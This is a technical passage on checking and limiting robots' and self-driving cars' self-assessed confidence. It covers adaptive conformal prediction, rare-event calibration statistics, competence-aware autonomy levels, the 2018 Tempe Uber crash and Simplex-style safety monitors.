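A robot can also adjust its bounds while it drives. Split conformal prediction fixes a bound from earlier recordings, but *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposed updating it after every prediction. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) used this method to plan around moving obstacles.

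Suppose the robot wants its bound on a person's position to fail 5% of the time. It keeps its last 99 prediction errors and a working failure rate a, which starts at 5%. At each update it does the following:

1. It sets the bound to the error with rank ⌈100 × (1 − a)⌉, counting from the smallest. At a = 5%, this is the 95th.
2. It observes where the person went and sets e to 1 if the prediction error exceeded the bound, and to 0 otherwise.
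3. It replaces a with a + γ(5% − e), where the learning rate γ determines how fast the bound adapts.

With γ = 0.02, a success raises a by 0.1 points and a miss lowers it by 1.9 points. One miss takes a from 5% to 3.1%, and the robot uses the 97th smallest error. A second miss in a row takes a to 1.2%, and the robot uses the largest error. A third takes a below zero, and the bound becomes infinite. Dixit and colleagues replace the infinite bound with the greatest physically possible error, given how fast the obstacle can accelerate. Each success then narrows the bound slightly. It takes 19 successes to offset one miss, so the method keeps the failure rate near 1 in 20.

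This works even if the errors change in unforeseen ways, because the argument doesn't depend on new errors resembling old ones. Over T updates, the average failure rate exceeds the target by at most (a₀ + γ) / (Tγ), where a₀ is the starting value of a. In the example this is 3.5 / T. At 20 updates a second, the failure rate over a 50-second trip is at most 5.35%, but over one second the bound is 22.5%.

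The guarantee therefore provides little assurance about any particular moment, and misses can cluster when they matter most. Suppose the people in a corridor stand still for ten seconds, during which the predictor makes 200 successful predictions and a rises to 25%. If somebody then starts to run and each error is larger than the last, the bound can fail 14 times in a row before it becomes infinite. The robot could hit someone in the 0.7 seconds this takes, before the bound has widened enough to help, yet the failure rate over the whole period is only 6.5%.

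Long forecasts delay feedback. The robot can check a prediction made two seconds ahead only after those two seconds have passed, and by then it has made 40 more predictions without learning of any error. The theorem in Dixit and colleagues' paper covers only predictions one step ahead and assumes that the planner can always find a path that respects the bound.

Dixit and colleagues tested their adaptive method in simulations of a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each target failure rate. The planner found a usable path in only 84% of runs at a 2.5% target and 81% at a 5% target. In the runs where it found one, the drone avoided the frisbee 99.2% and 100% of the time, respectively. A simpler method, which assumed normally distributed errors, found a path in 97% of runs at the 2.5% target and 98% at the 5% target, and the drone avoided the frisbee in all of those runs. The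 adaptive method let the drone pass closer to the frisbee, which they count as an advantage because the planner is less cautious. They attribute its failures to find a path to sudden changes in the bound when the learning rate is too high, and suggest using a backup controller in those cases.

### When people react to the robot

Some changes in the surroundings come from people's reactions to the robot. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this endogenous distribution shift. His method recomputes the bound after the controller changes, adjusts the controller to the new bound, and repeats. He gives conditions under which this process converges. In simulations with two or three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

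*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* simulates a car driving past a pedestrian, who moves away more strongly the closer the car comes. The car's predictor does not account for this reaction. At first the car keeps a wide margin, so the pedestrian reacts less and the prediction errors are smaller. Recalibrating on those runs gives a narrow bound, so the car then passes closer and the pedestrian moves further from the predicted path, often outside the bound. In the early rounds of recalibration, before the process settled, coverage fell to nearly zero against a target of 90%. These misses were not necessarily collisions, because the pedestrian was moving away from the car.

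The researchers' remedy is to narrow the bound more slowly. Let r be the current bound and q the bound that the latest runs would justify. Changing the bound changes the robot's plan, which in turn changes how people move. The number κ is an upper limit on how far their paths can shift for each metre by which the bound changes. The new bound r′ must cover both q and this shift:

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

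When q is smaller than r, the smallest bound that satisfies this is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others, starting with a bound of 8 m. Data from the first runs supported a bound of 1.31 m. With κ = 0.6, the formula gives (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 m. After four more rounds, the bound had fallen to about 1 m. The method maintained its 90% coverage target in both simulations. Its guarantee applies to each new plan, whereas adaptive conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over time.

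In the drone test, all the methods, including those without the allowance for reactions, avoided every collision, so the test doesn't show a gain in safety. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The slower method ended with a smaller bound than the alternatives and made better progress towards the goal. The proof that the bound settles also requires κ to be below one third, so it doesn't cover this test.

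The safety guarantee holds only if the first plan is already safe enough and there is a reliable limit on how strongly people react. Engineers can estimate that limit from recorded behaviour, but a child who runs towards the robot may exceed any limit estimated from adults. For a 90% target, the researchers' correction for limited data also requires at least 150 runs of each plan before the next change. They used 1,000 runs for the car and 200 for the drone. A delivery robot that replans for every trip would rarely repeat a plan that often.

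## Whether calibration can be checked when accidents are rare

Recalibration requires observed outcomes, but the corridor robot stops at a collision chance of only 1 in 10,000. At that level, a year of trips may contain no collision even if the robot's forecasts are ten times too low.

### The rule of three

Suppose the robot states a collision chance of 1 in 10,000 before every trip and then completes n trips without a collision. If the true chance is p and the trips are independent, a clean record has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, an engineer can rule out every p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest remaining p satisfies

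(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3 / n

Supporting the robot's estimate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trips without a collision, or about four years at 20 trips a day. If one collision occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000 trips.

A perfectly calibrated robot would usually fail this test. If the true chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 per trip, the probability of completing 30,000 trips without one is only 5%. To pass three times out of four, the robot would need a true chance of about 1 in 100,000.

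The trips must also be independent and take place under the same conditions. If the 30,000 trips consist of batches of a hundred near-identical ones, they support a limit of only about 1 in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the independence assumption and finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of failures spread out.

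### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of arithmetic to programs such as flight controls. A failure chance of 1 in a billion per ten-hour mission means one failure in 10 billion hours on average. Waiting for one would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They made an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait is 16 days. A collision forecast rarely qualifies for this exception, because only a real or simulated trip shows whether the collision happens. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful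 case, though unlikely to be practical in all.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does this calculation for cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a driverless car is no more deadly than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Estimating the corridor robot's collision rate with the same precision would take about 96 collisions and 960,000 trips.

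Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly reached the required 275 million miles, reporting 271.3 million without a human driver through June 2026. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a Tucson.com article, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was killed by another vehicle. If that death counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatalities. It also pools the miles from all its software releases, which is common in vehicle-safety research but means that the total doesn't measure the safety of any single version. The cars covered most of this distance while carrying the public, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what testing could prove before release.

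Even a much longer record would test only the cars' accident rate. Testing a planner's self-assessment also requires logging its forecast before each stretch of road.

### What the usual scores miss

Suppose the true chance of a collision is 1 in 1,000 on every trip, but the robot estimates it at 1 in 10,000. The table shows how little this tenfold error affects the scores. The last column shows how much the overconfident robot's score typically varies by chance over 10,000 trips.

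| Score | States the true 1 in 1,000 | States 1 in 10,000 | Difference | Chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.000999 | 0.001000 | 0.0000008 | 0.0003 |
| Log loss | 0.0079 | 0.0093 | 0.0014 | 0.003 |

The Brier score worsens by the squared error, (0.001 − 0.0001)², which is less than one millionth and nearly 400 times smaller than the chance variation. Log loss is more sensitive because it depends on the ratio between the probabilities, but it still worsens by only half the chance variation. Expected calibration error (ECE) would be about 0.0009, which looks excellent even though the two probabilities differ by a factor of ten.

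Scoring two forecasters on the same trips cancels most of the chance variation, but the engineer needs a second forecaster that is closer to the truth. It is simpler to add up the stated probabilities and compare the total with the number of collisions. Over 3,000 trips, the robot's forecasts add up to 0.3 collisions, while the true rate produces 3 on average. Two or more collisions would happen less than 4% of the time if the forecasts were right, and 80% of the time at the true rate. So 3,000 trips will usually reveal a tenfold error, although it takes 30,000 to support the robot's claim. The robot would have about three collisions in the 3,000 trips, and the total can miss errors when some forecasts are too high and others too low.

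### Near misses and milder crashes

Engineers can use events that happen more often than collisions to check calibration. If the robot brakes hard for an obstacle a hundred times for every collision, a collision chance of 1 in 10,000 per trip corresponds to a hard-braking chance of 1 in 100, which 300 trips can test. The engineer has to assume the ratio stays at a hundred to one.

Crash records give one way to check such an assumption. Milder crashes are common enough for outsiders to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In Waymo's own longer record, the published percentages imply about 180 crashes with an injury, of which 3 were serious or fatal. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about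 1,020 injury crashes, of which 58 would have been serious or fatal. Applying that human ratio to Waymo's 180 injury crashes would have predicted about 10 serious or fatal ones, and if that prediction were right, chance would produce 3 or fewer less than 1% of the time.

Here the stand-in was too pessimistic. The ratio changed partly because the mix of crashes changed. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The stand-in would be too optimistic for a robot that brakes smoothly for everything its lidar detects but drives into clear glass at full speed, because such a robot would have few near misses and a high collision rate.

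### Extrapolating from clearances

Instead of counting near misses, an engineer can record the smallest gap between the robot and any obstacle on each trip, fit a curve to the smallest of these gaps, and extend it to zero. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, supplies a family of curves for this. If 1% of trips come within 30 cm of an obstacle, the chance of a collision is

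P(collision) = 0.01 × (1 + 0.3ξ / s)^(−1/ξ)

where s, in metres, sets how quickly the probability falls as the gap shrinks, and ξ sets the shape of the curve near zero. When ξ is zero, the last factor becomes e^(−0.3/s). Extrapolation needs no collisions at all, but the answer depends heavily on ξ. The table shows three curves for 10,000 trips, 100 of which came within 30 cm.

| ξ | s | Trips within 20 cm | Trips within 10 cm | Expected collisions |
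|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.078 | 23 | 3 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.065 | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.052 | 20 | 6 | 2.2 |

With only 100 close passes, these curves fit the data almost equally well, yet the collision chances they imply differ by a factor of about 30. More close passes would narrow the range, but would not help with collisions that have a different cause, such as a pane that no sensor detects and that therefore never appears in the record of clearances. Butler and Finelli similarly argued that a model of software failure that is accurate at moderate failure rates may not be accurate at very low ones, and that no feasible experiment can show that it is.

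### Simulating dangerous cases more often

Ordinary simulation needs a million trips to produce a hundred collisions at 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling gets there faster by making dangerous cases more common and then correcting for it. Suppose that on 1 trip in 1,000 somebody steps out of an office in front of the robot, and the robot hits one in ten of them. The engineer simulates 2,000 trips and has somebody step out on half of them, which produces about 100 collisions. Each one gets a weight equal to its real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then

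100 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 1 in 10,000,

from 500 times fewer trips. To check calibration, the engineer gives the robot's forecasts the same kind of weights and compares their total with the weighted number of collisions.

The weights have to come from another source. If people actually step out on 1 trip in 200, the true risk is five times the estimate. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such methods typically need validated simulation models or fully specified assumptions.

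Real accidents are another source of dangerous cases. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about hazards that kill people now, but it excludes crashes that only a driverless car would cause. It also doesn't show whether the software could have predicted the 18% of crashes it failed to avoid.

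### Adding what engineers already know

Nobody starts testing in complete ignorance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, combine road tests with earlier evidence, such as the verification of a simple emergency-stop system. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, does not ask for a complete prior. The engineer states only a confidence θ that the risk is at or below some target ε. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement. After n clean trips, the confidence that the risk is below a limit p is at least

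θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If the limit is 1 collision in 10,000 trips and the target is 1 in 100,000, an engineer who is 90% sure beforehand that the robot meets the target needs about 8,300 trips without a collision to reach 95% confidence in the limit. One who is 50% sure needs 33,000, and one who is 10% sure needs 57,000. The 33,000 is slightly more than the rule of three requires, though the comparison is loose because that rule uses a different notion of confidence. The saving in trips comes almost entirely from the prior, and it is fragile. If the engineer who was 90% sure also assumes that no such robot can be safer than 1 collision in a million trips, a single collision in the 8,300 trips cuts the guaranteed confidence from 95% to 17%.

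*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post by a co-author of this work, acknowledges that strong claims are still hard to prove and depend heavily on prior confidence. The method is still better than choosing a convenient prior, because it shows how much the conclusion depends on the engineer's initial belief.

Redundancy is a tempting but risky basis for that belief, because sensors may not fail independently. If lidar and camera each miss one pane in 1,000, and do so independently, they both miss only one in a million. Butler and Finelli explain the risk of assuming independence using several versions of a program that check one another. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing will probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who assumes independence would then claim a rate of 3 in 100 million hours, which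 is over 300 times too low. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Clear glass would likewise make lidar and camera fail together more often than independence predicts.

### Needing only the right side of the threshold

An agent that only has to choose between stopping and proceeding doesn't need an exact probability. Suppose a robot stops when the risk of an accident exceeds 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 1 in a million in ordinary corridors and 1 in 100 near clear glass, the robot will still choose correctly when either forecast is off by a factor of ten. The engineer therefore doesn't need the 960,000 trips required to measure the rate precisely, but still needs 30,000 trips without an accident to show that the risk on approved trips is below the threshold. A robot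 whose true risk is 1 in a million has a 97% chance of passing that test.

Passing the test is also weak evidence about small groups of trips. Suppose 1% of approved trips go past clear glass that the robot has misjudged, and each of these trips has a 1 in 200 chance of a collision. Out of 30,000 approved trips, 300 would be of this kind, and the chance that all 300 end safely is 22%. The robot could therefore pass the test even if its risk on these trips is fifty times the threshold.

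Checking the decisions to stop is harder still, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad add that the log must record false alarms and missed hazards separately. In their example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two errors of each kind. If the log recorded only "four failures", the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed hazards would be 0.6 in 10,000 if none of the four were missed hazards and 1.8 in 10,000 if all were, so the log could not show whether the bound was below a limit of 1 in 10,000. They show that even cautious attempts to use such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

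The threshold is easier to change than the number of trips. If the robot drives slowly enough that a collision is 100 times as bad as a stop, instead of 10,000 times, it should stop at a risk of 1 in 100. Then 300 trips at that speed without a collision are enough to test a claim that approved trips stay below that risk.

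## How much an agent's confidence should be allowed to decide

When engineers cannot verify an agent's confidence at the probabilities that matter, they can still limit its influence on the agent's decisions. The table lists seven uses of a self-assessment, from least to most authority, with the consequences of an error in each direction. The reactive controller in the third row responds directly to nearby obstacles without planning ahead.

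| Use | If confidence is too high | If confidence is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Display to a person | The person stops watching and misses a hazard | The person takes over work the robot does well |
| Choice of speed and clearance | The robot cannot stop in time | Trips take longer and narrow gaps become impassable |
| Choice between a learned and a reactive controller | The learned controller stays in charge of a situation it cannot handle | The robot loses its more skilful controller and may get stuck |
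| Recovery behaviour, such as backing up | The robot carries on towards the hazard | The robot abandons good plans and may back into something |
| Request for help | The robot acts on a wrong guess | People answer needless questions and may start to ignore them |
| Handover of control | The person gets control too late | An unprepared person gets control for no reason |
| Refusal of a task | The robot starts a trip it should not make | Nothing gets delivered, and the robot never learns that it could have succeeded |

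Too little confidence can make an agent less safe. If a self-driving car underestimates its own ability and suddenly hands control to the driver, the driver may steer worse than the car would have.

A designer can contain overconfidence by letting the agent's self-assessment tighten limits but never loosen them. If the robot's stopping distance allows 1.5 m/s, low confidence may cut the speed to 0.5 m/s, but high confidence cannot raise it to 2 m/s. This rule doesn't prevent underconfidence from slowing the robot unnecessarily.

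### Learning how much autonomy to use

A robot can also use people's reactions to learn how much to do alone. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that chooses a level of autonomy along with each action.

| Level | What happens | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | A person carries out the action | None |
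| Verified | The robot asks before it acts | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | The robot acts while a person watches | Override or no intervention |
| Unsupervised | The robot acts alone | None |

The designer first sets the levels that the robot may use in each situation. A delivery robot might start with only the first two at doors and road crossings. A learned model then uses past feedback to estimate how likely the person is to approve, refuse or override each action. The planner includes these reactions in its forecasts, so it predicts, for example, that the robot will stay where it is after a refusal. It looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty, including a penalty for using the person's time.

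The system's competence for an action a in a situation s is the cheapest level l if the planner knew the person's true reaction probabilities:

competence(s, a) = the l that minimises Q(s, a, l)

Here Q is the expected cost of taking the action at that level and planning optimally afterwards.

Suppose that steering the robot through a door takes a person 120 seconds. Asking for approval takes 40 seconds, plus the 120 if the person refuses and has to steer. Supervision takes 20 seconds, plus 200 if the person overrides, because the robot is by then halfway through the door. If x is the chance that the person objects, the expected costs in seconds are:

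- no autonomy: 120
- verified: 40 + 120x
- supervised: 20 + 200x

Of the options that involve the person, supervision takes the least of their time when x is below 25%, and asking first takes the least when x is between 25% and 67%. Above 67%, the person should steer from the start. Driving unsupervised takes none of the person's time, so in this example the planner would choose it wherever it was allowed.

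The robot therefore needs the person's explicit permission before it tries a new level. Basich and colleagues prove that the system eventually settles on the best level in every situation. The proof assumes that every situation keeps recurring, that the person's reaction probabilities stay fixed, and that the robot can reach the best level from the ones it starts with. In simulation, a delivery robot needed roughly 275 to 375 feedback signals to learn its levels, and a car needed fewer than 60.

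The best level in this sense is not necessarily safe, because it depends on what the person believes the robot can do. If the person approves every trip past a clear pane, the robot learns that it needs little supervision there. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, see an advantage in relying on human judgement, because a person may know about hazards that the robot's sensors cannot detect, such as black ice or an obstacle in dense fog. The robot can respect the resulting limit without knowing the reason. The researchers also tried the approach on a prototype car in a preliminary test.

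### Missing details and changing operators

A robot that records doors only as open or closed cannot predict which closed doors a person will let it open. In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues let the robot add the missing detail itself. It looks for situations where it cannot predict the person's reaction, tests which unused information would improve the prediction, and adds the most useful item to its model.

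In 200 simulated delivery episodes on a campus, the robot found all four missing details that the person's reactions depended on: the size of a door, whether it could be pushed open, the visibility at crossings, and the time of day, which indicated how many pedestrians were around. It eventually used the best level in nearly all situations, while a version with a fixed model stayed at about 93%. The gap looks small because most situations contained no obstacle and so left nothing to learn. The fixed version also kept needing feedback at the same rate, while the other needed less over time. In a small physical test, a TurtleBot3 robot learned to take a longer route through doors it could push instead of asking a person to open doors it had to pull.

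The simulated person gave consistent answers 95% of the time, but real operators get tired, busy or disconnected. In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) criticise the original model for assuming a single operator who is perfectly consistent and never makes a mistake. Their planner tracks which operators are available and what state they are in. In a simulated drone photography task, it learned the best level for every situation, while the original planner did so for 78% of them.

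The researchers also compared the two planners after giving both full knowledge of their competence. The new planner scored 188 and the original 116. The new planner did worse on the task itself, scoring 213 against 260, but it lost only 24 points for using the operator's time, while the original lost 144. The ranking therefore depends on how heavily the score weighs the operator's time. The new planner also assumes that it always knows the operator's state.

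*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes that a robot take its supervisor's attention into account when it plans. If the supervisor's attention is fading, the robot might wait, ask for confirmation or carry on alone, depending on how each choice would affect that attention later. This matters most at the supervised level, where safety depends on a person who may have had nothing to do for an hour.

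### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software recorded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
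|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

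The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It also treated unknown objects as stationary.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator. Uber had added the delay for fear that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits.

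Those limits let the car decelerate at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its deceleration by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within them, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that moment the software still predicted that the object would stay in the next lane.

The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

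A self-assessment could have used the changing classifications as a warning. The changes began more than five seconds before impact and continued for several seconds, so a planner that slowed down for any object it could not classify consistently would have had time to act. But this rule is practical only if classifications seldom change on ordinary drives. Otherwise, the car would keep slowing for signs and parked vehicles.

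A separate safety system might also have prevented the death. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system on. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she kept walking, which gave her time to get clear of the slowed car.

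Uber's and Volvo's systems were difficult to run at once because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available alongside its own and changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when that object was reclassified. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

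### Keeping safety independent of confidence

An estimate of a sensor's reliability can fail when the sensor does if it is based on that sensor's data. Suppose the delivery robot's lidar misses a pane of glass on 100 of every 100,000 trips. An introspection model that reads the same lidar data may catch only a tenth of these misses, leaving 90. An ultrasonic sensor, which detects echoes from glass, might miss 1 pane in 20. If its misses are unrelated to the lidar's, both sensors miss the pane on only 5 trips, so the simple second sensor improves safety far more than a sophisticated analysis of the first.

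The Simplex arrangement, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, extends this independence to control. A capable but unproven controller drives the robot, with a simple, thoroughly checked controller as backup. Engineers work out the recoverable region, the set of situations from which the simple controller can always bring the robot to safety. A monitor switches to the simple controller just before the robot would leave that region.

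Suppose the robot drives towards a wall at 1.5 m/s, can brake or accelerate at 1 m/s², and has a monitor that checks the distance ten times a second. Before the next check, the unproven learned controller could speed up to 1.6 m/s and cover 0.16 m. The robot would then need 1.28 m to stop, so the simple controller must take over as soon as the wall is within 1.44 m. If the measurements and the braking figure are right, the learned controller cannot make the robot hit the wall, however bad it is and however high its confidence estimate.

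People move, so the monitor also needs worst-case reachability, a calculation of every position that somebody could reach before the robot stops. Assume that a person can approach at up to 2 m/s. At speed v, the robot takes v seconds to stop and covers v²/2 metres, while the person covers 2v metres. If g is the gap between them, the robot must keep to

v²/2 + 2v ≤ g.

With a gap of 3 m, the robot can drive at 1.16 m/s. This calculation doesn't use a prediction of what the person will do, so an overconfident prediction cannot make it less safe.

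However, the monitor needs sensors too. If it relies on lidar and the lidar misses the glass, it measures open floor and never switches controllers. A possible remedy is to give the monitor a different sensor and have it check only whether anything at all is within 1.44 m. Engineers can test that check more thoroughly than a system that must recognise every kind of object. In Tempe, the sensors detected something more than five seconds before impact, and the problem was how the software handled the detection. The remedy works only to the extent that the two sensors fail independently, and dirt or a power fault could affect both.

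Worst-case rules can also stop a robot completely. If somebody might step out 45 cm in front of it at any point in a corridor, the formula limits it to 0.21 m/s, so a 40 m corridor takes more than three minutes instead of 27 seconds. If the rule also forbids situations in which a person could walk into the stationary robot, the robot cannot enter the corridor at any speed. This is the freezing robot problem again, except that here the caution is a deliberate part of the design.

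One remedy is to replace the worst-case limit with a bound learned from data, as Thumm and colleagues did for a robot arm, but this makes safety depend on a statistical estimate again. Alternatively, engineers can keep the worst-case limit and use the robot's self-assessment to avoid reaching it. A robot that expects trouble in a glass corridor can use the goods entrance instead, so the monitor that enforces the limit rarely has to stop it. If the self-assessment is overconfident, the robot loses time to emergency stops, but the monitor still protects it.

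### Showing confidence to people

A person can also act as the independent monitor, and seeing the machine's confidence may help. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested this with a decision aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw its confidence update continually. The second group had fewer stalls caused by icing, judged the aid's accuracy better, and was more likely to reverse an initial response that did not work.

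An overall reliability figure has no resolution, because it is the same in easy and difficult cases. The updated display showed the pilots when the aid's confidence was lower.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested reports in which a robot assesses its own ability before it starts a task. The reports used the factorized self-confidence method that Israelsen and colleagues describe. In an online experiment, people supervised a robot navigating across a grid and could switch between driving it themselves and letting it drive. The researchers measured trust by asking people about it and by observing how they divided control between themselves and the robot. When people received the report, their trust matched the robot's ability more closely, performance improved, and the trust they reported rose slightly.

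The two studies support different uses of confidence estimates. A report before departure helps a supervisor decide how closely to watch the robot, whereas the pilots benefited from updates during the flight, when they could still change their response. In both studies, the estimates that helped people contained real information about performance, but a robot's estimates may not. For example, the language model in CAPEX greatly overestimated its chances of success, so a supervisor who trusted its figures would intervene too rarely.

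A lack of warnings can also mislead an operator. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and on the last trip the car gave no warning of the hazard until 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. A display that kept showing high confidence while the agent faced clear glass could encourage the same complacency.

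### Testing both triggers with the same fallback

Researchers could test how much to rely on a robot's self-assessment by giving three versions of the robot the same planner and the same fallback, such as braking to a stop, and varying only what triggers the fallback. The first version would stop when a separate sensor detected an obstacle within a set distance, the second when the robot's confidence fell too low, and the third in either case.

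A robot that stops more often may have fewer collisions only because it spends less time moving. The researchers would therefore adjust the triggers until all three versions stopped equally often on ordinary trips. They would then run each version on the same routes, with and without clear glass, fog and dirt on the lens used for the self-assessment, and compare collisions, completed trips and travel times. They would need about 900 independent trips per version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 5% to 2.5%.

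In Huang and colleagues' simulated test, a stronger policy took over when confidence was low. They did not compare confidence with a separate safety sensor, so the test does not settle how much should depend on an agent's confidence.

If the third version collides less often than the first, even with a dirty lens, engineers have good reason to let low confidence trigger the fallback. If that advantage disappears whenever the lens is dirty, they should use confidence only to choose routes and to lower the speed within the monitor's limits. The second version tests the boldest claim, that a self-assessment can replace the separate sensor. To support it, the second version would have to match the first on trips past clear glass and on trips with a dirty lens, because in those conditions the self-assessment is most likely to fail along with the perception it is meant to check.
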